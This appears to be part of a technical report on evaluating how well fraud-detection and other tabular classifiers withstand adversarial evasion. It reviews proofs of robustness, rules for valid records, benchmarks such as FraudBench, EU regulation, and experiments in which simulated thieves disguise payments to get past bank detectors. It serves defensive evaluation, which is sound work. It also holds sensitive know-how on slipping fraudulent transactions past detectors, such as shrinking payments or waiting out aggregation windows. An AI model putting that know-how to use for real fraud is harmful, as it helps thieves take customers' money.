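If a closed-box attack does better than an open-box attack with the same budget, the open-box result is unreliable. Masked gradients are one possible reason, but there are others. Simonetto and colleagues' gradient attack failed on botnet data where a search attack succeeded, and dependencies between features were a more likely cause than masked gradients. Whatever the reason, the evaluator should not report the open-box attack's failure as evidence of robustness.

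### Failed attacks and proofs

Even if ten attacks fail on an input, a different attack or a longer search may succeed. In the same botnet experiment, a network called RLN still classified 94.0% of malicious records correctly after a search of 100 rounds, but its accuracy fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000. Two other networks withstood even the longest search, though evasive inputs could still exist for them.

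A proof, or certificate, shows that no possible input within the attacker's budget evades the detector. For the linear three-feature detector, an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can lower the example input's score from 2.7 to 2.7 − 2ε at best. That score is still positive for any ε below 1.35, so no evasive version of this input exists within such a budget. The integer program for tree ensembles, described under open-box attacks, can find attacks and can also prove that none exist within a given budget.

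For neural networks, one approach is to work out the range of values that each unit could take. Consider a tiny network with a single feature and the score

*s* = max(0, *a*) − max(0, *a* − 1) − 0.5

When *a* is 1 or more, the first two terms differ by exactly 1, so the score is always 0.5 and the detector flags the input. A verifier that calculates the range of each term separately gets these results for *a* = 2:

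| Budget | Range of *a* | First term | Second term | Lowest score the verifier can't rule out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1 | proved safe |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5 | undecided |

The second result is undecided even though no evasive input exists. The verifier does not account for both terms depending on the same *a*, so it allows a combination that can never occur. More exact methods avoid this problem but take much longer, and Vassilev and colleagues list heavy computation and poor scaling to large networks as the methods' main weaknesses.

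Randomised smoothing works differently. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and uses the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the detector flags a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, then no change with an L2 length below

σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is about 1.16. In practice, the evaluator can only estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee uses a cautious lower estimate and holds with high probability. It also applies only to the smoothed detector, which may be less accurate than the original.

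Attacks and proofs work best together. If attacks succeed on 20% of the malicious inputs and a verifier proves another 65% safe, the true share that an attacker could get through is between 20% and 35%. A proof does not cover larger changes or other distance measures. For example, a proof for small changes to the payment amount would not apply if a thief sent the payment to a different kind of merchant.

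### Records that could exist

So far the attacker could choose any combination of feature values, but many combinations match no real transaction. Take an invented detector with the score

*s* = 0.004 × amount + 0.002 × 30-day total + 0.5 × number of transfers in 30 days − 4

The customer has made three transfers this month, totalling €600, and a thief wants to send another €600. The new payment counts towards both aggregated features, so the total becomes €1,200 and the number of transfers becomes four. The score is 2.4 + 2.4 + 2 − 4 = 2.8, and the detector flags the payment.

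An attack that treats the three features as independent might keep the amount at €600 but lower the total to €550 and the number of transfers to 1, giving a score of 0, which passes. These values are impossible because the total can't be smaller than the payment it includes, and nobody can undo the customer's three earlier transfers. The thief can change only the amount. Reducing the payment by €1 also reduces the total by €1, and together these changes lower the score by 0.006. To pass, the thief has to cut the payment to about €133.

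Waiting can also help the attacker. If the three earlier transfers drop out of the 30-day window and the customer makes no others, the original €600 payment scores only 0.1. A test that keeps the customer's history fixed would miss this, so it can underestimate the attacker's chances as well as overestimate them.

Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues formalised the problem in 2020, distinguishing the feature space, where most attacks calculate their changes, from the problem space of real objects. They also constructed working Android malware that evaded a detector. After an attack in feature space, the attacker must still find a real object with the desired features, and there may be none. Working directly with real objects avoids this but requires a lot of resources. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* cites earlier research as evidence that attacks on features can adequately replace attacks on real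 objects if they obey the rules for valid records.

Those rules are of four kinds. They fix which features the attacker can change, the smallest and largest value of each feature, its type (a count has to be a whole number, for instance), and its relations to other features. In loan data, for example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. An attack can include such a rule as a penalty:

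penalty = max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

A record with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 2, and a valid record has a penalty of 0. The attack changes records to fool the model and reduce the penalties at the same time. Alternatively, it can repair the record after every step, or ignore the rules and let the evaluator discard invalid records at the end.

How an evaluator handles invalid records can bias a test in either direction. Counting them as successful evasions makes the detector look weaker than it is. Discarding them may make it look much stronger than it is, because an attacker who knew the validity rules would have searched for valid records from the start.

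### FraudBench

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how large this effect is for financial data. They used four public datasets, in which the positive cases are frauds or loan defaults:

| Dataset | Subject | Records | Positive cases | Main rules for valid records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | none known |
| IEEE-CIS | online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | one value per category; no negative amounts or counts |
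| Lending Club | loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | instalment formula; limits on account numbers; one loan term |
| Sparkov | simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | one value per category; ranges for amounts and locations |

Most features in the CCFD dataset are anonymised mixtures of the original ones, so outsiders can't tell which records would be valid. Zeng and colleagues used the dataset as a control, where the treatment of feasibility should make no difference.

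They tested three families of model: a neural network with two hidden layers; XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees; and an ensemble that averages the outputs of those two and a logistic regression. The main attack was the improved gradient attack of Simonetto and colleagues, with ten steps and an L∞ budget of 0.1 on standardised features. They ran it on the neural network under four protocols:

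- **Unconstrained:** the attack ignores the rules.
- **Filtered:** the attack is the same, but only valid records count afterwards.
- **Repaired:** the software corrects the record after every step of the attack.
- **Repaired and restricted:** the attack can also change only the features that a real attacker would control.

The instalment formula shows how a repair works. For a loan of *L* with monthly interest rate *r* and a term of *t* months, the monthly payment is

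instalment = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)^*t* / ((1 + *r*)^*t* − 1)

A loan of €10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of €332.14. If the attack lowers the loan to €9,000 and leaves the instalment unchanged, no lender could have produced the record. The repair changes the instalment to €298.93, and the attack continues from the corrected record.

#### Results of the four protocols

The table shows the neural network's PR-AUC and, in brackets, the number of feasible successes, meaning valid records whose predicted class changed. All figures are averages over three runs. Filtering has the same number of feasible successes as the unconstrained attack because it uses the same altered records.

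| Dataset | No attack | Unconstrained | Repaired | Repaired and restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 (0) | not run | not run |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |

On the Lending Club data, the unconstrained attack fooled the model easily, but it changed the loan amount, interest rate and instalment separately, so the altered records almost never satisfied the formula linking them. An evaluator who filtered out the infeasible records afterwards would have found 3.7 feasible successes and might have called the model safe. When the rules and the attacker's limits were built into the attack, the number was 2,832.3.

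Restricting the attacker raised the number of valid successes from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3 because the share of successes that were valid rose from 73.2% to 100%. Dividing each count by its share gives about 2,830 changed predictions in both cases. The restriction therefore had almost no effect on how many predictions the attacker changed, and it stopped the attack from altering fields that would have made the record invalid.

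On IEEE-CIS, the restriction had the opposite effect, cutting the feasible successes from 93.7 to 4.3 and bringing PR-AUC almost back to its level without an attack. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on features that the attacker can't change, such as the payment platform's internal risk data. A test therefore has to check separately whether a record is valid and whether an attacker could produce it.

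The Lending Club test set has about 26,800 records, so 2,832 changed predictions are roughly 11% of it. Because predictions can change in either direction, the total may include sound loans that the attack turned into predicted defaults, a change that would not benefit the borrower.

The budget also prevents the attack from changing a category, such as the type of card, even though this change may be easy for a thief. The software stores a category as a row of zeros with a single 1. A budget of 0.1 lets the attack lower the 1 to 0.9 and raise a 0 to 0.1, but the repair then restores the original category because it still has the highest value.

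#### Tree models and closed-box attacks

XGBoost has no useful gradient, so Zeng and colleagues tested it with Square Attack, the random search described under closed-box attacks. Which model looked best depended on the protocol. On IEEE-CIS, the unconstrained attack left the neural network with a PR-AUC of 0.109 and XGBoost with 0.037. After filtering, XGBoost led with 0.548, and the network had 0.432.

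This reversal is weaker evidence about robustness than it seems. On all three datasets with known rules, the neural network's filtered score nearly equals its score without an attack. In the gradient attack on IEEE-CIS, no altered record was valid, so filtering should have left nothing to score, yet the paper reports a PR-AUC of 0.433, the same as without an attack. The software apparently restores the original record whenever the altered one is invalid. If so, the filtered ranking mostly shows which model is best on unaltered data. The benchmark includes XGBoost because boosted trees are common in real fraud detection, but Zeng and colleagues didn't run Square Attack with repairs, so XGBoost has no constraint-aware test.

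They also ran HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, on XGBoost. On CCFD it reduced PR-AUC to 0.002, about what a random ranking would achieve when 0.17% of payments are fraudulent. Square Attack left it at 0.774. The attacks probably had unequal budgets, so these figures don't show that HopSkipJump is stronger. Square Attack's changes were limited to 0.1, but the paper gives no limit for HopSkipJump, which normally changes an input as much as it needs to cross the boundary and then tries to shrink the change. If large changes weren't discarded, the 0.002 shows only that evasive inputs exist at some distance. On the other two datasets where both attacks ran, the results were close, at 0.060 against 0.037 on IEEE-CIS and 0.185 against 0.179 on Lending Club.

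#### Defences and limits

Zeng and colleagues compared two defences for the neural network. Adversarial training adds attacked records with their correct labels to the training data. Input validation, in their version, moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. The table shows PR-AUC under the repaired and restricted attack, or under the unconstrained one for CCFD:

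| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Input validation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets with known rules, and it helped most on Lending Club. Input validation never helped. This makes sense with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations, because a change that small rarely pushes a value past the limit of three standard deviations, while the correction distorts unusual records that nobody has attacked. The ensemble did best on CCFD but very badly on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, so combining models is not enough by itself to defend against evasion.

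On IEEE-CIS and Lending Club, the adversarially trained network scored higher under attack than the undefended network did without one (0.453 against 0.433, and 0.316 against 0.308). The training may have produced a better model, or it may have made the gradients less useful to the attack. The paper reports neither the defended networks' scores without an attack nor their scores under a closed-box attack, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

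The experiments used a 10% sample of each dataset and three random seeds. For CCFD, that leaves a test set of about 5,700 payments with roughly ten frauds, which explains why its results varied so much between runs. The budget isn't measured in money, so a successful attack doesn't show how much a thief could steal. The benchmark treats each record as a separate row and ignores the order of payments, so it can test rules within a record, such as the instalment formula, but not how aggregated features depend on a customer's past.

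### Comparison with Tabular Bench

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) evaluated more than 200 models in *Tabular Bench*, an earlier benchmark that covers more types of neural network but less finance. They used the only five datasets they found that were public and real, with two classes and known relations between features. These cover loans, botnets, phishing, malware and intensive-care patients, but not payments. The loan data come from Lending Club, as in FraudBench.

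Their attack combines the gradient method with the evolutionary search and has an L2 budget of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of risky loans that each network classified correctly, before and after the attack:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 → 7.9 | 73.9 → 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 → 0.0 | 69.5 → 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 → 2.4 | 65.5 → 10.4 |
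| STG | 66.4 → 53.6 | 15.6 → 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the five networks performed almost equally well on unaltered loans, but their accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to 53.6%. Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN far more robust but made STG and TabNet much less accurate. After this training, the attack lowered STG's accuracy by only 3.5 points, but that small loss is not evidence of robustness because STG's accuracy on unaltered loans was already low.

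Simonetto and colleagues also trained networks on additional synthetic records. No method of producing these was best in all 20 combinations of dataset and network, but the simplest, Cutmix, was best in 7. Cutmix combines half the features of one record with half the features of another from the same class. On the phishing data, when the budget was ten times larger, TabNet still classified over 40% of malicious addresses correctly with adversarial training and synthetic records, but none with adversarial training alone.

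Both benchmarks show that a test without the rules for valid records is a poor guide to robustness. In *Tabular Bench*, how well ordinarily trained networks resisted unconstrained attacks was unrelated to how well they resisted attacks that followed the rules, so an evaluator who used the simpler test could choose a less robust network. The two benchmarks' results aren't comparable because they use different budgets, measures and versions of the loan data.

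*Tabular Bench* also has a stronger attack. Zeng and colleagues left the evolutionary search for future work, so their 4.3 feasible successes on IEEE-CIS come from a gradient attack alone. That figure is a minimum, and a search within the same limits might find more, since the gradient attack failed completely on the botnet data where the search succeeded.

### Legal and supervisory duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions model evasion. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs and, where appropriate, to have measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. It doesn't specify a test attack, a perturbation budget or a maximum evasion rate.

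Most bank fraud detectors fall outside this duty. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and its entry on creditworthiness and credit scores exempts systems that detect financial fraud, as *Annex III Classification*, a guide by the compliance vendor Glacis, explains. The law firm William Fry, in an article on *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) that Mondaq republished, concludes that the exception applies only if fraud detection comes before every other purpose. A credit-scoring model that also looks for fraud would therefore remain high-risk. William Fry adds that the pricing of life and health insurance has no equivalent exception, unless the fraud detector is a separate system.

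The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, moved the start date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Of the datasets in FraudBench, only the loan data represent a use that Article 15 will cover, and the neural network was easiest to evade with valid records on that dataset.

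The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks to test the computer systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. At least every three years, banks that supervisors select must also undergo a threat-led penetration test, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. The law doesn't specifically require evasion tests of machine-learning models, but a penetration test could include one if the bank and its supervisor agree that fraudsters are a relevant threat. Unlike the benchmarks, such a test would also cover the rules, alerts and investigators around the model.

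## Experiments on fraud detectors at different levels of attacker knowledge

Few researchers have attacked the same fraud detector with different amounts of knowledge about it. Carminati and colleagues made the fullest comparison in 2020, using the four hypothetical attackers described earlier. The payments they used date from 2012 to 2015, so the results may not apply to the detectors banks use now.

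### Six detectors and four attackers

The payments were real online transfers in two datasets from the same bank. The older set held 548,833 transfers by 53,243 customers, and the newer one held 470,801 transfers by 58,481 customers. Neither contained known frauds, so Carminati and colleagues worked with bank staff to add synthetic ones at a rate of about 1%. These imitated two common schemes, the theft of login details and malware that hijacks a customer's own transfers.

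Six detectors were trained on the first four months of the newer dataset, and the simulated attacks took place in the fifth. The detectors were a random forest, XGBoost, a logistic regression, a neural network with two hidden layers, an autoencoder combined with a random forest, and BankSealer, the bank's existing anomaly detector, which is based on customer profiles. Each detector could flag up to 1% of payments.

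Each attacker planned 1,600 fraudulent payments, tested them on a model of their own, and submitted only those that this model passed. None of the attackers could query the bank's detector first. They differed in the model they used:

- The closed-box attacker trained a random forest on the older dataset, without knowing the bank's features.
- One partial-knowledge attacker trained a random forest on the bank's own training data, also without knowing its features.
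- The other partial-knowledge attacker trained a random forest with the bank's features, but on the older dataset.
- The open-box attacker used an exact copy of the bank's detector.

Carminati and colleagues tested three scenarios, dividing the 1,600 payments among 80, 160 or 320 customers. They ran each experiment ten times with randomly chosen victims and averaged the results. The table shows the evasion rate as a range across the three scenarios. The second column shows the share of ordinary synthetic frauds each detector missed before any attack.

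| Detector | Missed before attack | Closed-box | Partial: training data | Partial: features | Open-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 60–63% | 57–59% | 52–65% | 100% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% | 87–89% | 85–93% | 100% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80–87% | 76–83% | 73–93% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Autoencoder and random forest | 10.3% | 54–84% | 45–78% | 64–90% | 100% |
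| BankSealer | 88.5% | 75–95% | 75–94% | not run | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives the overall range as 60% to 100%, but its detailed results go down to 45%.

Partial knowledge of the detector made little difference to the attacks' success. This is most surprising for the random forest, because the attacker who knew its features also happened to use the same algorithm and lacked only the newer data. The attacker who had the newer data but not the features did slightly worse than the closed-box attacker.

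Knowing the features seemed to help the attacker evade the combination of autoencoder and random forest. However, this attacker's substitute model also passed fewer of the planned payments in every scenario (41.7% instead of 58.5% in the first), so the higher evasion rate may come from submitting only the safest payments.

Because both datasets came from the same bank, even the closed-box attacker had data that closely resembled the target's. An attacker with another bank's data might do worse.

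### Interpreting the 100%

The experiment's design guaranteed the open-box attacker a perfect evasion rate. The attacker submitted a payment only if an exact copy of the detector passed it, and identical models give the same payment the same score. The rise from about 60% to 100% is therefore a poor measure of how much a bank gains by hiding its model.

The share of planned payments that the copy passed is more informative. It was 31% to 39% for the random forest, 68% to 78% for the neural network and 97% to nearly 100% for the logistic regression, and the attacker gave up on the remaining payments.

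The next table shows the total stolen in millions of euros, first by the closed-box attacker and then by the open-box attacker. The attackers planned to steal €4 million, €16 million and €24 million in the three scenarios, so the columns aren't comparable with each other.

| Detector | 80 victims | 160 victims | 320 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.65 → 1.58 | 2.72 → 4.98 | 8.08 → 7.70 |
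| Neural network | 1.59 → 2.53 | 6.36 → 10.92 | 13.95 → 18.24 |
| XGBoost | 1.27 → 2.38 | 5.11 → 9.13 | 13.38 → 17.57 |
| Logistic regression | 2.33 → 3.99 | 7.87 → 15.83 | 16.19 → 23.20 |
| Autoencoder and random forest | 0.34 → 1.20 | 2.33 → 5.06 | 11.77 → 6.65 |
| BankSealer | 2.14 → 3.89 | 5.72 → 3.52 | 11.67 → 5.28 |

Full knowledge usually increased the total stolen, by 31% to 72% against the neural network. But in four of the 18 comparisons, the open-box attacker stole less than the closed-box attacker. Carminati and colleagues had made the open-box attacker cautious to make sure that 100% of its payments passed, so it probably held back some that would have passed.

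Full knowledge also let the attacker avoid alerts entirely. When the bank used the random forest, the closed-box attacker triggered at least one alert on 68% to 93% of the victims' accounts, even though most individual payments passed. With the neural network, the attacker triggered at least one alert on 22% to 44% of accounts. Carminati and colleagues argue that the high risk of discovery would deter a real thief from attacking a random forest this way.

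The closed-box totals are sometimes lower than expected from the evasion rates. In the first scenario against the random forest, the payments were worth €4 million in total. The attacker submitted 58.5% of them, and 63% of those passed. That should come to about €1.5 million, but the reported total is €0.65 million. Part of the gap may arise because the evasion rate is an average over victims. The total may also leave out payments made after the first alert on an account, although this isn't in the published formula.

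### Evasion compared with ordinary misses

A detector that misses most ordinary frauds will probably miss most disguised ones too. The logistic regression caught only 46.2% of frauds before the attack, so its miss rate could rise by at most 46.2 percentage points. The closed-box attacker raised it by about 44 to 46 points, compared with 56 to 59 for the random forest and 72 to 76 for the neural network. By this measure, the attack harmed the random forest more than the logistic regression, although the random forest was still a much better detector.

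BankSealer caught only 11.5% of ordinary frauds and missed the other 88.5%. In two of the three scenarios, it missed a smaller share of the closed-box attacker's payments (81% and 75%). The high evasion rate against BankSealer is therefore very weak evidence that the attack worked. Carminati and colleagues say they couldn't tune BankSealer as they had tuned the other detectors, so they kept the settings of the bank's analysts, who mainly distrusted transactions from abroad.

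All six detectors had the same alert budget in the test before the attack. Their published scores give about 1.36 alerts per fraud, calculated as recall divided by precision. The comparison is still only approximate, because the ordinary frauds and the attackers' payments followed different patterns. All the frauds were also synthetic, so neither miss rate measures how a detector would have performed against real thieves.

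### Learning from accepted and refused payments

The attackers in the 2020 experiment prepared their payments in advance, while the attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* learns only from which payments the bank accepts or refuses. It has no training data, substitute model or transaction history. Lunghi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error. Their program submits payments and becomes more likely to repeat choices that succeeded. Each attempt uses new card details, so the program needs a pattern that works across many cards.

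In the simplified target system, the classifier was either a random forest or a neural network, and a rule refused any payment with an extreme feature value. On simulated card payments, the two models caught 82% and 81% of ordinary frauds.

The table shows the average success rate up to each point, including early failures. In the harder setting, the attacker neither knew nor controlled the features computed from the customer's and the payment terminal's past transactions.

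| Setting | Detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features under the attacker's control | Random forest | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| All features under the attacker's control | Neural network | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Customer and terminal features unknown | Random forest | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Customer and terminal features unknown | Neural network | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

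In the harder setting, about 240 of the first 300 payments and about 930 of the first 1,000 got past the neural network, so the success rate for the 700 payments after the first 300 was about 99%. Against the random forest, the same calculation gives about 25% for those 700 payments and 29% for the last 3,000. The program learned to evade the neural network within a few hundred attempts but learned very little about the random forest in 4,000.

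Attacks on the neural network succeeded more often when the attacker controlled fewer features, possibly because the program had fewer choices to learn.

Lunghi and colleagues also tested mimicry, in which the attacker had a sample of genuine payments and imitated their typical values. In the harder setting, the best version of this attack succeeded 26% of the time against the random forest and 33% against the neural network. Giving the attacker the whole training set instead of 1,000 payments made almost no difference. In the 2020 experiment, too, more data from the bank was of little use by itself.

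The random forest's advantage was smaller on real card payments. After 4,000 attempts, the attack's average success rate was between 0.64 and 0.91 against the random forest, depending on how many features the attacker controlled, and between 0.93 and 0.96 against the neural network. The random forest did clearly better only when the attacker controlled a quarter of the features. Because the features are anonymised, Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which ones the attacker could control. The features a real thief could control might be either more or less useful than the ones they chose.

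#### Limits of the experiment

Lunghi and colleagues balanced their datasets, so that frauds were as common as genuine payments. This probably makes the random forest look stronger than it would be in a bank. On the simulated payments, its precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.82 imply that it flagged about 4% of genuine payments. If only 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, a million payments would produce about 43,000 false alarms and 1,640 correct alerts. A bank would have to raise the threshold for flagging a payment, which would let more frauds through.

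The number of attempts is also unrealistic for most thieves. At a success rate of 0.28, 4,000 attempts lead to 2,880 refusals, and the bank may block the card after any of them. Even the neural network refused about 60 of the program's first 300 attempts. The detector also returned every decision immediately and was never retrained. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that delayed feedback, features with fixed categories and limits on how often a thief can attempt fraud would complicate a real attack, and they don't present the program as ready for use against a working bank.

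### Attacks on customer profiles

Some of the same researchers had tested BankSealer in an earlier study, *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018), on 718,927 transfers by 92,653 customers. They built the customer profiles from seven months of data and used the following month for the attack.

The attack was called mimicry because the fraudulent payments resembled the customer's own. The attacker also knew BankSealer's algorithm and the victims' transaction history, and used a copy of the system to calculate risk scores, so the attack was close to open-box as this report uses the term.

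With 1% of transactions reviewed, BankSealer caught between 3% and 20% of the disguised frauds:

| Number of frauds | Caught among customers with enough history | Caught among all customers |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 19–20% | 5–8% |
| About 10,000 | 3–4% | 3% |

For ordinary frauds sent over domestic connections to domestic accounts, the same review caught 70% among customers with enough history and 65% among all customers. These figures are far above the 11.5% recall in the 2020 experiment, which used different data and synthetic frauds. BankSealer's performance on ordinary frauds evidently depended heavily on its settings and on the frauds in the test.

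The low figures for 10,000 frauds result mostly from the alert budget. The budget was 1% of the month's transactions, or about 600 to 700 payments, so the bank could have caught at most about 7% of the frauds however well BankSealer ranked them. Among customers with enough history, 82% to 90% of the payments at the top of the ranking were fraudulent. An attack on this scale would have been obvious to the investigators, though they couldn't have examined every payment.

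The study also reports detection rates of 85% to 88% for customers with enough history, assuming that investigators review as many payments as there are frauds. That is about 10,000 payments, more than ten times the 1% budget.

The smaller attack is a better test of how well the frauds were disguised. Investigators would have had to review 5% of transactions to find all 100 or so frauds among customers with enough payment history, and 11% to find them among all customers. Customers with few past payments have less reliable profiles, which made it easier to hide frauds among their transactions.

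*FRAUDability* (2023) describes an attack on an autoencoder-based fraud detector. The attack uses the fast gradient sign method, or an iterative version, to either maximize profit or delay detection as long as possible. The purpose is to estimate how susceptible individual customers are to fraud, since the same detector may protect some better than others.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) presents an open-box gradient attack on neural networks that detect money laundering from the pattern of transfers between accounts. The attack alters the structure of the payment network. According to the paper, adversarial training makes the detectors more resistant to it. These detectors classify transactions, so this isn't a test of an unsupervised detector.

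### From a substitute to the real target

Attacks that succeed in the laboratory may fail against a working system. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony (2021) tested attacks in both settings in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*.

Cartella and colleagues used German loan applications rather than payments in their laboratory experiment. An XGBoost model correctly rejected 82 risky applications, and the attacker tried to alter each one until the model accepted it, using Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO.

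With their usual settings, all three attacks failed on every application. The software counted any risk score below 0.5 as a success, but the model rejected applications that scored above 0.192, so an attack that lowered a score from 0.6 to 0.4 would have stopped too soon. Once Cartella and colleagues corrected the threshold, each attack succeeded on all 82 applications. The success rate was still 100% when they required valid values and allowed changes only to fields that an applicant could edit. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

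Because employees may also read the applications, Cartella and colleagues gave the attacks a distance measure that discouraged changes to the fields employees were most likely to check. Across the 82 applications, this reduced Boundary Attack's changes to those fields from 592 to 214.

Cartella and colleagues then used a substitute model to build 44 altered fraudulent transactions and submitted them to a system in production. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction, but automatically accepted only 6 (13.6%). With such a small sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. They kept the details of the system confidential, so readers cannot tell which of its features stopped the other 38.

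The 13.6% evasion rate is far below the closed-box rates in the 2020 experiment. A production system may have extra rules and checks that a laboratory model lacks. The altered transactions may also have passed the substitute model by too small a margin, and Cartella and colleagues planned to aim for a lower score in later attacks.

#### Conflicting results on transfer

In a 2020 side experiment, Carminati and colleagues considered an internal attacker who injects aggregated features. A simple gradient attack fooled a neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered frauds also fooled a random forest trained on the same data and features.

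In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the fast gradient sign method to attack a logistic regression trained on the anonymised European card data that FraudBench also includes. The attack reduced the model's recall from 0.92 to 0.56. Of the 36 altered frauds that got past the logistic regression, 34 also got past a random forest trained on the same dataset, a transfer rate of 94%.

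The 94% figure comes from a small number of payments, and the attack changed every feature by 2.2, regardless of the feature's scale. In one example, this reduced the amount from €19.73 to €17.53. But 28 of the features are anonymised, so it is unclear whether the altered payment could exist. The attack in the 2020 side experiment also made large changes without producing valid payments. Neither result is a reliable estimate of how often an attack using a real payment would transfer to another model.

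The logistic regression result is also odd because recall stayed at 0.56 however much Fok and colleagues increased the perturbation budget. A logistic regression computes a linear score and then converts it to a probability, so a large enough change in the right direction should get any fraud past it. Gradient masking on the frauds that the model was most certain about could explain the result. If so, the logistic regression is even easier to evade than the results suggest.

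### Random forests and neural networks under attack

The 2020 experiment and *FRAUD-RLA* both found that random forests were harder to evade than neural networks. The agreement is useful because the 2020 attacker used a substitute model and never saw the target's outputs, while the *FRAUD-RLA* attacker learned only from those outputs.

Accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't fully explain the difference. In the 2020 experiment, the random forest also caught more ordinary frauds than the neural network (96.2% against 86.7%). But in *FRAUD-RLA*, the two models had almost the same recall on simulated payments and still differed greatly under attack. The difference was even clearer on an artificial dataset where both models caught every ordinary positive case. When the attacker controlled only a quarter of the features, the average success rate after 4,000 attempts was 0.03 against the random forest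 and 0.96 against the neural network.

The use of decision trees doesn't explain the random forest's advantage either. XGBoost also consists of trees and caught 93.6% of ordinary frauds in the 2020 experiment, but its closed-box evasion rate of 80% to 87% was close to the neural network's. *FRAUD-RLA* didn't test boosted trees, so the advantage may be specific to random forests.

A better explanation may be that the random forest relied more on features that the attacker couldn't change. On the simulated payments, removing the attacker's control of the customer and terminal features reduced the final success rate against the random forest from 0.75 to 0.28, but didn't reduce it against the neural network. Lunghi and colleagues didn't measure how much each model used these features, but they are studying whether training a classifier to favour features that an attacker can't know or control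 makes it more robust.

If this explanation is right, random forests should lose much of their advantage when an attacker can change most of the input. Some evidence supports this. When the attacker controlled every feature in *FRAUD-RLA*, the final gap narrowed to 0.75 versus 0.89. In Kantchelian and colleagues' work on handwritten digits, where the attacker could change any pixel, the random forest was among the easiest models to evade.

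*Boundary on the Table* (2025) gives further evidence that tree models can be vulnerable, in this case to an attack that sees only the model's labels. On credit card approval data, it reports a 96% success rate against CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, and similar rates against several neural networks. Credit card approval is a different task from fraud detection, and the result again concerns boosted trees rather than random forests.

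The model that looks strongest can also change with the test, as Zeng and colleagues found with XGBoost and a neural network. A bank choosing between a random forest and a neural network would therefore learn more from testing both on its own payments, against an attacker who controls only what a thief could, than from the average result on other datasets.

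## Whether secrecy protects a detector

Banks keep the details of their fraud detectors secret. The usual argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers evade a detector more often if they have the model.
2. A bank can keep its model out of attackers' hands.
3. Therefore, keeping the model secret reduces successful evasion.

Experiments support the first premise, though the size of the effect varies. The second is harder to defend. Even if both are true, many evasion attacks may still succeed, and secrecy can have drawbacks.

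### How much the exact model helps

The design of Carminati and colleagues' bank experiment guaranteed the open-box attacker a 100% evasion rate, so a study of cars gives a more informative comparison. A car's electronic parts exchange short messages over an internal network without encryption or authentication, so an attacker who controls one part can send false messages. Some detectors look for messages whose contents don't fit recent traffic.

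In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) attacked six intrusion detectors for cars, using traffic recorded from real cars. Two were autoencoders, and the other four predicted the next message and flagged large errors. The open-box attacker used the target detector itself to alter malicious messages. The partial-knowledge attacker had the target's training data but not its design, and trained substitute detectors of other designs. The closed-box attacker trained substitutes on separate data.

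All three attackers used the same gradient methods. The strongest was DeepFool, which treats the detector as linear near the current input, jumps just past the point where that linear version would cross the threshold, and repeats this until the input passes. The table shows the average fall in recall, in percentage points:

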